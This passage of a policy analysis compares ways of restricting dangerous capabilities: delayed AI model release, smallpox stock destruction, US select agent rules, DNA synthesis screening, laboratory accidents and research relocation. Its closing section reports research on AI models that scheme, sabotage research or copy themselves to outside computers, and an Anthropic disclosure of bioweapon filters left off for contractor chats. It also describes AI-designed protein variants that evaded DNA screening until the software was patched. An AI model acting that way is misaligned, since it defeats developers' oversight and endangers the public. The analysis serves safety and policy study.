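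The three proposals are still plans, so there are no results to judge yet. They would help officials decide when to restrict a model, which is harder in biology because the danger is likely to grow gradually. But none of them would produce vaccines or masks. SecureBio credits Glasswing with giving defenders time to strengthen critical infrastructure, a more favorable assessment than Anthropic's own in October. Even that modest success depended on thousands of programmers who could start work the same day. In biology, five months' warning would be much more useful if the factories, trial networks and stockpiles already existed.

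### How to tell whether a delay was well used

The best time to judge a delay is when a comparable open-weight model comes out. Independent testers could run the new model on the April and current versions of the software that Glasswing partners had scanned, and of similar software from companies outside the programme. If early access worked, the model should find far fewer serious flaws in the partners' current software than in their April versions, and the drop should be larger than at the other companies. The results would also give a measured value for *s* in the worked example, the share of normal defensive progress that takes place before release.

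The testers would then need to know how many people had installed the fixes. For internet-connected equipment, they can often estimate this by checking its software version. Anthropic could help by publishing the partners' fixes by date and severity, as it already does in part for open-source software. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* complained that almost none of the flaws in the May figures had a patch and that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for the data. Anthropic's public record now includes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which lets people confirm later that Anthropic did not alter it, but this can't show whether, for example, a water company has updated its pumps.

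Attack records would provide slower but more direct evidence. If the delay helped, then once the capability had spread, organisations that used the partners' software should suffer fewer successful break-ins through newly discovered flaws than similar organisations that did not. Biological attacks are too rare for this comparison, so officials would have to show a defence that did not exist when the delay began, such as a working test in local laboratories or a drug that protects animals against the agent.

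## Restricting access to dangerous pathogens and synthetic DNA

Withholding a paper limits who can learn to make a dangerous pathogen. Governments can also restrict access to the pathogen itself, and have done this most successfully with the smallpox virus.

### Smallpox

The last person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977. After that, the main danger was the virus stored in laboratory freezers, and at first nobody knew how many laboratories had it. The World Health Organization (WHO) had started looking for them in 1975 by asking governments and the directors of 823 virus laboratories, and by searching medical journals for anyone who had published work on the virus. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter of the WHO's 1988 history of the eradication campaign, reports that 75 laboratories held the virus.

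The WHO asked these laboratories to destroy their stocks or hand them over to one of its reference centres. By July 1977 only 18 still had the virus. Most of those gave it up after a laboratory in Birmingham, England, caused an outbreak in 1978. By the end of 1983 the only known stocks were in Atlanta and Moscow, and Russia later moved its stock to Siberia.

Directors had little reason to refuse. Many had kept the virus only to compare it with samples from suspected patients, and there were no more patients. South Africa's health ministry was the last to agree, but by then scientists had copied the virus's DNA in separate fragments, which they could study without the live virus.

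The plan also depended on smallpox infecting only people. A campaign to eradicate yellow fever, begun in 1915, failed because monkeys also carry that disease. To rule out the same problem, investigators looked into thousands of smallpox outbreaks in Africa and Asia and never traced one to an animal. If monkeys had carried the virus, removing it from laboratory freezers would have achieved far less.

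International inspection came later and is limited. The WHO inspects the two remaining stores of smallpox virus, most recently visiting Atlanta in the spring of 2026, and an advisory committee reviews proposals for research on the virus. But the WHO could not check what other laboratories had done with their stocks, which countries gave up "on a good-faith basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Smallpox Destruction Debate*.

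Several laboratories reported in good faith that they had no smallpox virus, then found some. Scientific American's *Who Remembers Smallpox?* recounts that in 2014 a US government employee clearing out a laboratory refrigerator found six vials, probably forgotten since the 1950s. The Soviet Union, which held one of the two official stocks, had also secretly produced the virus as a weapon.

Even so, the restriction almost certainly lowered the chance of another smallpox outbreak. The last recorded cases, in 1978, came from a laboratory, so each laboratory that gave up the virus removed a possible source of another outbreak. If all 75 laboratories had been equally likely to release it, reducing them to two would have cut the chance of a release by 97%. A release would now do more harm, because countries have stopped vaccinating and most people alive today have no immunity.

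### The select agent rules

Most dangerous pathogens still cause disease, so laboratories need samples to diagnose infections and work on treatments. The US select agent rules therefore limit who may hold these samples but do not try to eliminate them.

The rules go back to 1995, when an Ohio man with white supremacist links obtained plague bacteria by mail from a commercial collection. Owning the bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. In 1996 Congress ordered the health department to list dangerous agents and control their transfer. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* attributes the law to concern about how easily people could obtain such organisms.

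The 1996 law largely did not affect laboratories that already held a listed agent and never shipped it. That changed after someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and politicians in the autumn of 2001, killing five people. A law passed that October barred certain people from possessing listed agents, and a second law, in June 2002, required laboratories to register any they held.

Before working with a select agent, a laboratory must now register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or, for agents that threaten animals and plants, with the Department of Agriculture. The registration covers particular agents, rooms and people, and the laboratory must name an official responsible for compliance.

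The FBI then checks everyone who will have access. The law excludes "restricted persons", including people with certain criminal records and temporary residents from designated countries, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*. Laboratories that hold the agents most open to misuse, known as Tier 1, must also keep assessing whether their staff are suitable.

The laboratory writes a security plan, locks up the material and records what it holds and who enters. Government inspectors check these measures. Both the laboratory and the recipient need approval for each shipment of an agent, and the recipient must confirm that it arrived. Laboratories must report any theft, loss or release at once.

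Anyone repeating the 1995 order today would need a registration, an FBI check and an approved transfer, and a supplier who sent the bacteria without them would be breaking the law.

The Federal Select Agent Program published its latest annual figures in September 2025. In 2024 it had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people with current clearance. It refused access to 18 people and carried out 196 inspections. Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. They recovered the material in one case and attributed the other eight to record-keeping errors. None of the 273 releases they reported made anyone ill.

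These figures are consistent with a system that works, but they don't show how many attacks it prevented. People who expect to fail the FBI check probably don't apply, so the 18 refusals are a poor measure of how many people the rules kept out. Thefts are also reported only if laboratories notice them, and an inventory is a weaker check on organisms that multiply than on a metal such as uranium.

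The rules also leave other sources open. Anthrax bacteria live in soil, and farm animals carry several of the most commonly registered agents. Officials have found select agents at unregistered facilities at least 100 times since 2003, according to the training website WorkTraining's summary of a government notice. The rules make these organisms harder to get, especially in a form already isolated and identified, but they cannot reduce the number of sources to two.

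### The cost to research

In 2010 a team led by Elizabeth Casman at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure how much the 2001 and 2002 laws had hindered research. The team counted papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus from before and after the laws and compared the counts with US research funding. It also tracked who wrote the papers and who worked with whom. As a control, it used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the laws did not cover.

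Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that US funding produced about 17 anthrax papers per million dollars before 2002 and only three afterwards. Graber reports in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* that the number for Ebola fell from 14 to six. There was no such drop for the bacterium used as a control.

Scientists told Casman that paperwork could double the time a project took, and that research money went to guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, said clearance for its most secure laboratory had taken about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months just to start training in a less secure one. Her laboratory had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany that was taken from a US soldier killed by the virus.

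The rules probably don't explain the whole increase. The government spent heavily on biodefence after the anthrax letters, and fields that grow this fast often produce less per extra dollar. New buildings also cost a great deal before they lead to any publications. *Klebsiella* research, the control, had no comparable boom, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the money.

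The laws did not shrink the field either. The number of papers and authors rose, and more institutions worked together. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but fell in some kinds of anthrax research. However, more authors left the field than before, taking their hands-on skill with them.

The lost efficiency can cancel part of the security gain. In the worked example, a rule that halved the initial rate of misuse but doubled the time defences need to halve that rate would leave the expected total misuse unchanged. After 2002, Congress avoided much of this problem by funding more research, so the restrictions raised public spending more than they reduced the total amount of research.

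### A virus built from ordered DNA

Controls on a material rely on people having to get it from someone who already has it. As early as 1988, the WHO's historians noted that molecular biologists could get around this by rebuilding the smallpox virus from its DNA, though it would take considerable, "albeit misguided", effort.

Thirty years later, a team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta in Canada published an account of doing this with horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is not known to harm people. The team had no sample of the virus. It ordered pieces of DNA from a commercial supplier and assembled them. Tonix, a US drug company that hoped to develop a vaccine, paid for the work.

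Evans argued that the project could lead to a safer vaccine, and that governments needed to know that such work had become possible. Critics replied that scientists already knew this in principle, and that a published demonstration would mostly help someone who wanted to make smallpox. Both sides therefore accepted that locking up the last samples no longer guaranteed that nobody else could obtain the virus.

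US oversight did not cover the project. The US review policy for dual-use research applied to federally funded institutions and a short list of agents, but this laboratory was Canadian and privately sponsored, and its virus was not on the list. The select agent rules do cover genetic material that can produce an infectious select agent virus, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 legal analysis. But for viruses they cover only whole genomes, and leave out shorter sequences that could still be dangerous.

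Making a virus from synthetic DNA still takes skill, and making smallpox is much harder than ordering the DNA. But the number of people who could do it now depends on training and equipment, both of which are spreading, rather than on access to the two laboratories that store the virus.

### Screening DNA orders

Governments have responded by shifting controls from the virus to the supply of DNA. Most laboratories buy DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare each one with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If the software flags an order, a specialist decides whether the customer has a good reason for it.

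Screening synthesis orders works the same way whichever AI model the customer used, if any. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls synthesis a key choke point because it turns a digital design into physical material. Screening can therefore still stop someone after an open-weight model has made a restriction on AI ineffective.

For years screening was voluntary, and companies that screened bore costs their competitors avoided. A 2024 US framework tied screening to federal research money but relied largely on companies to vouch for themselves. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced it with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027.

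Under the new policy, anyone with federal life science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a certified supplier must verify its customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen orders above a short minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised.

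An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal grants for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

But the policy does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, while one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The horsepox project would again have fallen outside the rule because its sponsor was private. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the rest of the market, and major US suppliers have backed such legislation.

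Older equipment is another gap. The policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026). Manufacturers may offer to buy the older machines back but don't have to. NIST also has no guaranteed funding for its new duties, and a future president could rewrite the whole policy without Congress.

The UK published voluntary screening guidance in 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding duties for suppliers as part of its Biotech Act. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that US rules may spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy could, because foreign suppliers that want American customers will have to meet them. This is plausible for large exporters, but US rules give a small company that sells only in its own country no reason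 to change.

### How well screening works

Screening by only some suppliers is a serious weakness, because a buyer refused by one can try another. By 2030, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants outsiders to remain unsure which suppliers might let an order through, so publishing a full list of those that fail would undermine that aim.

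In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested the screening systems of four DNA companies. The team, led by Microsoft researchers, used AI to design more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and checked whether the systems recognised the DNA that would encode them. Developers had built these systems mainly to recognise natural sequences, and the systems missed thousands of the variants.

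The team worked with the companies to fix the software before publishing. In a second trial, the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous variants, according to GlobalSpec. The team ran the trials on computers without making the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful, especially since redesigned proteins often don't work.

The missed 3% is therefore not an estimate of how often an attack would succeed. A supplier can also turn down a customer even if the order looks harmless. But the 97% detection rate applies only to the variants in the trial, which were made with the design tools of the time, and to companies that installed the repair. As the tools improve, someone will have to keep testing and updating the software. NIST's new duties include such tests, which depend on its budget.

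The repair went faster than most repairs in Project Glasswing because a few specialists maintained the screening software and could update it centrally. The people building the defence also had what they needed before the public learned of the problem, unlike in the botulinum toxin case.

AI developers can also help DNA companies screen orders. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a proof of concept in which Google DeepMind showed that a design tool can put a hidden mark in the proteins it produces without spoiling their function. A DNA company could look for the mark to identify orders that came from an AI tool. A missing mark would not mean that an order was safe, because other tools don't add one.

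Even perfect screening would cover only DNA that is ordered. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it. She would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whatever the source of an outbreak.

### What makes a material controllable

Differences between the three controls help explain how long each has lasted. The same comparison can be made for an AI model's weights, its training data and the chips it runs on.

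| Feature | Smallpox virus | Other select agents | Synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical form | Live virus in a freezer | Live organisms or toxins | Physical, but made from a digital file |
| Known holders | Two | 230 registered US organisations | Many suppliers, and laboratories with their own machines |
| Other sources | None in nature, but synthesis may become one | Often soil, animals or patients | Suppliers that do not screen |
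| Cost of giving it up | Low once the disease had gone | High, because research and diagnosis need it | Very high, because most of modern biology uses it |
| Outside checks | WHO inspections of both stores | US government inspections | NIST tests, under a policy that takes full effect in 2027 |

Smallpox stocks were easy to inspect because few laboratories held them, but the small number was partly a result of the other features. The number of laboratories fell from seventy-five to two because most no longer had a use for the virus, and it stayed low because nobody could collect more from nature. An order to give up anthrax bacteria would have met far more resistance and achieved less. Registration and vetting are a reasonable second best for a material that many people need, as long as someone pays for the extra work.

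Physical material is easier to control than data because it is slower to copy. A laboratory that wants a pathogen has to receive a shipment or grow its own stock, and officials can license or inspect either step. A DNA sequence in a database can reach thousands of people at once, so controls on synthetic DNA have to apply when someone turns the sequence into a molecule. Those controls will work only while most people rely on a supplier or a machine that checks orders.

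Because of DNA synthesis, part of what the smallpox restriction had prevented permanently is now only delayed, but the delay has been very long. About 34 years passed between the closing of the last known stocks outside the two remaining stores and the publication of the horsepox synthesis. In that time the United States stockpiled enough vaccine for its whole population, and by 2021 its regulators had approved a safer vaccine and two drugs against the disease. Scientists tested the drugs on live virus from the two stores, which they could not have done if the WHO had carried out a 1986 recommendation to destroy it.

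## Accidents, insiders and relocated work in biological research

Controls on pathogens reduce the number of people who could cause harm with them, but some people still need access, including staff at the two remaining smallpox stores and at the 230 US organisations registered to hold select agents. The controls achieve less if these people cause harm, or if the work moves to a place with weaker controls.

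### The anthrax letters

Between 4 October and 20 November 2001, 22 people in the United States developed anthrax after someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two senators and several news organisations. Five of them died. The FBI spent 600,000 hours on the case. In February 2010 the Department of Justice concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had acted alone (*Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*). Ivins had died of an overdose in July 2008, so no court tested the evidence against him.

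If the FBI was right, the attacker, Ivins, was someone any system of restricted access would have trusted. He had worked on anthrax vaccines for years and had helped the FBI examine material from the letters.

Part of the case against him was genetic. The letters contained the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and later shared with laboratories around the world. Investigators found several genetic variants in the letters and matched them to a flask of spores that the Army institute had kept since 1997. The FBI asked the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, to review this work. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found the results consistent with an origin in that flask but said they did not prove it, because the same mutations could have arisen independently in another culture.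 The FBI had not explored that possibility rigorously, and its instructions to laboratories for submitting comparison samples had been too imprecise.

The council concluded that the science alone could not settle where the spores came from. It took no view on Ivins's guilt and did not assess the FBI's other evidence, such as his unusual late-night hours in the laboratory. The doubt about the flask matters more for the case against Ivins than for the wider question of access, because the letters contained a well-known laboratory strain that very probably came from a laboratory, whoever posted them.

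The checks Congress introduced afterwards would not necessarily stop such a person. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the FBI check as a search of databases for records such as criminal convictions and long involuntary stays in hospital, so a respected scientist with a clean record would pass. Some laboratories had also begun to assess whether their staff were still reliable, but GAO found that nobody had evaluated what these programmes cost or whether they worked.

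### More laboratories and more people

The response to the letters also increased the number of insiders. The government spent about $1 billion a year on new biodefence research, which needed secure laboratories. Biosafety level 4 laboratories, the most secure kind, are for the most dangerous germs, such as Ebola. For most of the previous 50 years, only two US institutions had them. By 2009 the country had seven such laboratories in operation and expected to have 13.

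GAO's figures for organisations registered with the CDC show how fast level 3 work grew:

| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with level 3 laboratories | 150 | 242 |
| Level 3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 |
| People approved for access to select agents | 8,335 | 10,365 |
| Inspectors | 25 | 28 |
| Level 3 laboratories per inspector | 17 | 49 |

These figures probably exaggerate the growth in laboratories. An organisation could count a single room or a whole suite as one laboratory, and some organisations may have been slow to register rooms they already had. GAO had no comparable figures from before the attacks, because full registration became compulsory only in November 2003. But much of the growth was real, since a professional association, counting separately, found that state public health laboratories had 69 level 3 laboratories in 2001 and 139 in 2003.

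If each approved person adds the same small risk of deliberate misuse, 24% more people means 24% more risk from insiders. Closer vetting may have offset some of this increase. Nobody in government calculated the combined risk, because each agency judged only its own needs and none was responsible for the total.

Adding insiders can still reduce total risk if they produce defences. In the worked example, research that let defences halve misuse in 10 months instead of 12 would lower expected misuse by about 1.2 percentage points. The expansion would then have reduced total risk as long as the extra staff and laboratories added less risk than that. The growth of Project Glasswing involved the same trade-off.

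The number of people with access has since fallen to 8,902, even though the Federal Select Agent Program's latest count includes people registered through the Department of Agriculture and the 2004 and 2008 figures do not. About a fifth fewer organisations were registered in 2024 than in 2015.

### When the people inside make mistakes

The last person to die of smallpox was the victim of an accident. Janet Parker was a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England who worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory. She fell ill in August 1978 and died a month later. Her mother caught the disease from her and survived. The head of the laboratory, Henry Bedson, killed himself while Parker was still in hospital. Nobody has established how she caught the virus. An official inquiry suggested that it reached her through a ventilation duct, but a court did not accept this and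 cleared the university.

Parker did not work with the virus. A rule that limits who may handle a pathogen does not protect people in the same building if containment fails.

SARS, a severe lung disease, spread to many countries in 2003 before health officials stopped it that July. Laboratories have caused most of the few cases recorded since. The first was a graduate student in Singapore in August 2003, who was studying West Nile virus and did not know that SARS had contaminated the samples. Officials traced 84 contacts and quarantined 25 at home, and none fell ill. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, investigators found poor records, faulty equipment and inadequate training. In December, a researcher caught SARS at a military laboratory in Taiwan. In April 2004, infections at the national virology institute in Beijing led to an outbreak in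 which a laboratory worker's mother died.

In June 2014, staff at a US CDC laboratory sent colleagues anthrax samples that they wrongly believed were dead. Dozens of people may have been exposed, though none fell ill. The CDC stopped shipping dangerous material from its high-level laboratories while it reviewed its procedures. Days later, GAO called oversight of such laboratories fragmented and self-policing, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. GAO had made much the same criticism five years earlier.

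In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had made a similar mistake for about a decade, sending live anthrax to dozens of laboratories in the United States and abroad. Again nobody fell ill. The select agent rules require approval for each transfer, but they don't apply to dead bacteria. Because the Army laboratory thought its anthrax was dead, it sent the shipments without approval, and some went to laboratories that had never registered to hold live anthrax.

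The largest accident of recent decades happened in 2019 at a factory in Lanzhou, China, that made vaccines for livestock. The factory used expired disinfectant, and bacteria that cause brucellosis escaped into the surrounding area. The disease causes fever and joint pain that can last for months, and 10,528 people caught it.

| Accident | Known infections | Effect beyond the laboratory or factory |
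|---|---|---|
| Smallpox, Birmingham, 1978 | 2 | A photographer died and her mother fell ill |
| SARS, Singapore, 2003 | 1 | No spread |
| SARS, Taiwan, 2003 | 1 | No spread |
| SARS, Beijing, 2004 | 11 | Spread to relatives and others, with one death |
| Anthrax, CDC, 2014 | 0 | None |
| Anthrax, Dugway, found in 2015 | 0 | Live bacteria reached dozens of other laboratories |
| Brucellosis, Lanzhou, 2019 | 10,528 | Nearly all the harm |

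### How many accidents there are

In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched journals, databases and online reports for every published infection and escape. They found 309 people infected in laboratories, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes, 12 of which went beyond the laboratory's outer barrier. Mistakes in procedure caused 69% of the infections. About half of the 309 people had caught one common type of *Salmonella*, many of them in a single outbreak linked to US teaching and hospital laboratories. Only 42 had caught a pathogen that safety officials place firmly in the two most dangerous groups.

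These totals are far below the true number of accidents, and Blacksell and colleagues acknowledge that they may be only "the tip of the iceberg". Reporting is mostly voluntary, and laboratories have reasons not to disclose accidents. A worker who catches a common illness may never learn that it came from work. The United States accounts for 77% of the infections, which probably reflects how often its laboratories publish their accidents more than how safe they are.

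The total depends heavily on the search. A later review by an overlapping team, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, more than twice as many as the first review. The three extra years are unlikely to explain the difference, so the later team must have found many cases that the first had missed or excluded.

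Researchers also disagree about what to count as one accident. Blacksell and colleagues list three SARS escapes in 2003 and 2004. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* counts six, because it treats the Beijing cases as four separate escapes from the same laboratory. The eight deaths exclude the mother in Beijing because she did not catch SARS in a laboratory.

US select agent laboratories are legally required to report releases, so their figures should be more complete. The 273 releases reported in 2024 include needle injuries, animal bites and spills, and most never threatened anyone outside the room. Somebody may have been exposed in 231 of them, and 945 people received medical checks or treatment. None fell ill, but one of the 215 releases reported in 2023 made a worker ill, according to the Federal Select Agent Program.

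Of those 945 people, 876 were exposed in unregistered hospital and other diagnostic laboratories, often because staff handled a patient's sample before anyone knew what was in it. Tighter limits on research would not prevent these exposures, because the pathogens come from patients.

The federal numbers are also a poor guide to change over time, because laboratories have probably become better at reporting releases. HHS and USDA, the two departments that run the programme, received 83 reports of theft, loss or release in almost four years to the end of 2006, or about 21 a year. The later yearly figures for releases are more than ten times as high, even though the number of approved people fell.

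To turn any of these counts into a rate, researchers need to know how much work people did. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 11 infections reported in the US from 2004 to 2010, when roughly 10,000 people had approved access. That suggests about one infection a year for every 6,400 people with access. But the 10,000 include maintenance and security staff, and some scientists may handle a live pathogen every day while others do so twice a year. Infections per thousand hours of a particular kind of work would be a more useful measure, but nobody records those hours. Even the number of level 3 laboratories worldwide is known only from a rough estimate of several thousand.

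Exemptions can also hide harm. The Federal Select Agent Program says that no laboratory worker has died because of select agent work in a regulated laboratory since the program began in 2003. In 2009 a geneticist at the University of Chicago died of plague he caught from a weakened strain in his laboratory, but the strain was exempt from the rules, so the program's statement can still be correct. Outsiders also have trouble checking the figures for a particular place. Richard Ebright, a biosafety expert at Rutgers University, told the Ohio television station WKYC that an earlier edition of the federal report was nearly useless to local governments because it did not name the laboratories involved.

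Even a complete count would be a poor guide to the worst case. The factory accident in Lanzhou caused 34 times as many infections as Blacksell and colleagues found in laboratories over two decades. The average number of infections in the years before the accident would not have shown that one that size was possible.

COVID-19 makes this problem far greater, because laboratory accidents have killed either a small number of people since 2000 or many millions, depending on how the pandemic began. Some scientists think that the virus passed to people from animals sold at a market in Wuhan, where many of the earliest known patients had been. Others suspect an accident connected with research on related viruses in the same city, and point out that China has not released records that could settle the question. US intelligence agencies have disagreed about the origin. The debate was still going on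 in February 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *US Biodefense Policy Under Scrutiny* (2026).

### The race to make insulin

A restriction can also cause people to move their work. The best-documented example comes from the 1970s, when scientists first learned to move genes between species using a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared accidentally creating a new disease. Researchers paused certain experiments in 1974, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. Donald Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes a participant who recalled that the scientists could deal with some basic questions only "in great disorder" and did not confront others at all.

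In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which Fredrickson then directed, issued guidelines that banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of containment, from P1 to P4. The guidelines applied only to institutions that received NIH money. The next month Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard University, went further and suspended experiments at the two strictest levels, P3 and P4. The suspension was for three months, later extended by three more, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

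At the time, people with diabetes used insulin from pigs and cattle, and several groups wanted to make human insulin in bacteria instead. Three of them dealt with the rules in different ways.

In early 1977, a group at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the NIH's rules by copying the rat insulin gene with a carrier (a small loop of DNA that takes a gene into bacteria) that the NIH had not yet certified. The group then repeated the work with a certified carrier that was technically inferior and, by one historical account, less safe. In that case the rule delayed the work by several weeks without making it safer.

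The Harvard group, led by Walter Gilbert, worked for a year in a P3 laboratory at the nearby Massachusetts Institute of Technology while Harvard finished its own (*A Scientific Race*, The Harvard Crimson, 1978). In July 1978 the group produced bacteria that made a form of rat insulin. Work with human DNA required a P4 laboratory, and the group had no access to one at home, so in August it took the experiment to Porton Down, the British government's centre for research on biological and chemical weapons. *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (Chira, 1978) reported that one contaminated tube had ruined the results and that Harvard then told its researchers to work more carefully.

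Genentech, a small new company in California, won the race. Working with scientists at City of Hope, a research hospital near Los Angeles, it built the genes for human insulin chemically instead of copying them from human cells, and in August 1978 its bacteria produced the hormone (*The New Insulin*, Invention & Technology). This method avoided the strictest requirements, which reflected a fear that DNA from human cells might carry unknown genes. Genentech also had no NIH grant, so the guidelines did not bind the company itself. Irving Johnson of Eli Lilly, the drug company that brought the insulin to market, later wrote that work on it had begun before any federal guidelines for commercial or large-scale production existed.

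The rules were only part of the reason Genentech won. *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) attributes the company's success largely to its goals. Genentech wanted a product it could sell, while the university groups also wanted to learn how natural genes work, and a synthetic gene was less useful for that. Genentech might well have chosen to use a synthetic gene even without the guidelines.

None of this appears to have made the work more dangerous. The Harvard group moved its experiment into stronger containment than it had at home, in a country with its own rules for such research. The contaminated tube spoiled the data, but no one reported that it endangered people. A gene that Genentech had designed itself was less likely to contain anything unexpected than one copied from human tissue. The guidelines therefore changed where and how scientists worked, and perhaps who finished first.

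The danger the NIH guidelines were meant to contain also turned out to be small. The NIH made major revisions in December 1978 and relaxed the guidelines further as experience grew. The Harvard group had crossed the Atlantic to meet a requirement that might have been much weaker a few months later.

The case still showed that the federal guidelines could not have stopped a private company from doing a truly dangerous experiment with little containment. Bills to cover industry failed in Congress. Many companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, but a company in a hurry could have ignored them.

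### Whether limits in one country push research to another

In the insulin case, scientists went abroad to a stricter laboratory because they had no permitted place to work at home. This only partly supports the argument, often made by people who oppose limits on dangerous research, that the work will simply move abroad to laboratories with weaker safety rules.

Other familiar examples are only weak evidence that restrictions move research elsewhere. The Canadian team that rebuilt horsepox worked outside US oversight, but it had not moved to Canada to escape a US rule. Ron Fouchier's bird flu experiments took place in Rotterdam with US government money, which shows that research is international but not that a restriction displaced it. Elizabeth Casman's study of the US select agent laws found mixed changes in foreign collaboration but did not establish that particular projects had moved.

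The best measurement comes from stem cell research, a field unrelated to dangerous pathogens. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. At least one leading researcher, Roger Pedersen, left California for Cambridge, England. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern compared later US publications in the field with an estimate of US output without the policy. Actual output fell 35% to 40% short of that estimate, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. It then recovered, led by scientists at elite US universities and those who worked with foreign partners.

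This is good evidence that scientists adapt to a limit on funding, partly by working with people abroad. But most stayed, and some research was lost or delayed for years. Stem cell research is also easier to move than work on dangerous pathogens. It was popular, promised treatments and could attract private and state money. A level 4 laboratory costs far more to build than a stem cell laboratory, few countries have one, and a scientist cannot take a select agent abroad without permission.

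The effect of a limit on total risk depends on how much of the work moves and how much more dangerous it becomes. Suppose a limit stops ten equally risky projects, and four of them restart in countries where an accident is twice as likely. Total risk from those projects falls by 20%. If six restart there, it rises by 20%. The limit increases risk only when the share of work that moves, multiplied by the ratio of the new risk to the old, is greater than one. More than half the work would have to move if accidents are twice as likely abroad, and more than nine tenths if they are 10% more likely.

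Nobody seems to have measured either number for dangerous pathogens. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) compares US laboratory safety guidance with that of other large economies. Such comparisons can show where a scientist might find looser rules, but not whether anyone moved because of them. To find that out, researchers would need to list the projects that a government had refused or stopped funding, then check whether the same experiments later appeared elsewhere, who paid for them and what containment they used. A national limit could plausibly push work abroad, but without that information the evidence is too weak to assume that relocation cancels the limit's benefit.

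## Risks that remain inside AI developers

When a developer withholds a model from the public, its staff still use it, much as approved scientists still work with a restricted pathogen. The model may help build its successors, thieves may steal its weights, and it may act outside the limits the developer set.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that testing a model just before release does little about risks that arise earlier. Many developers' safety policies at the time centred on such tests. Pre-release testing suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. But someone could steal an AI model, or misuse it from inside the company, before any customer saw it. The model could also pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

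METR added that training a model is harder to undo than using it. A developer can stop public misuse by taking a hosted model offline and staff misuse by ending internal use, but the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist. METR therefore wanted developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before staff used it widely, and to secure its weights before building a stronger model.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, focused on two much larger dangers. First, a company might unknowingly hand its research to a "scheming" model, which covertly pursues its own goals and uses the work to gain resources and avoid control. Second, AI might speed up a company's research so much that the company gains enough power to threaten democratic institutions before anyone outside notices. Stix and colleagues expected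 companies to release less over time, because a model that can do AI research may be worth more to its developer than to any customer, and they thought some models might never be released.

Both dangers are still scenarios. The evidence so far concerns weaker safeguards inside companies and models that broke into other people's computers.

### Safeguards and security inside the company

Safeguards that protect a public service do not automatically cover everyone who works for the developer. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons had not covered its contractors' chats for eleven months, until April. The gap affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A limit on public access would not have closed this gap, whether or not any contractor misused it.

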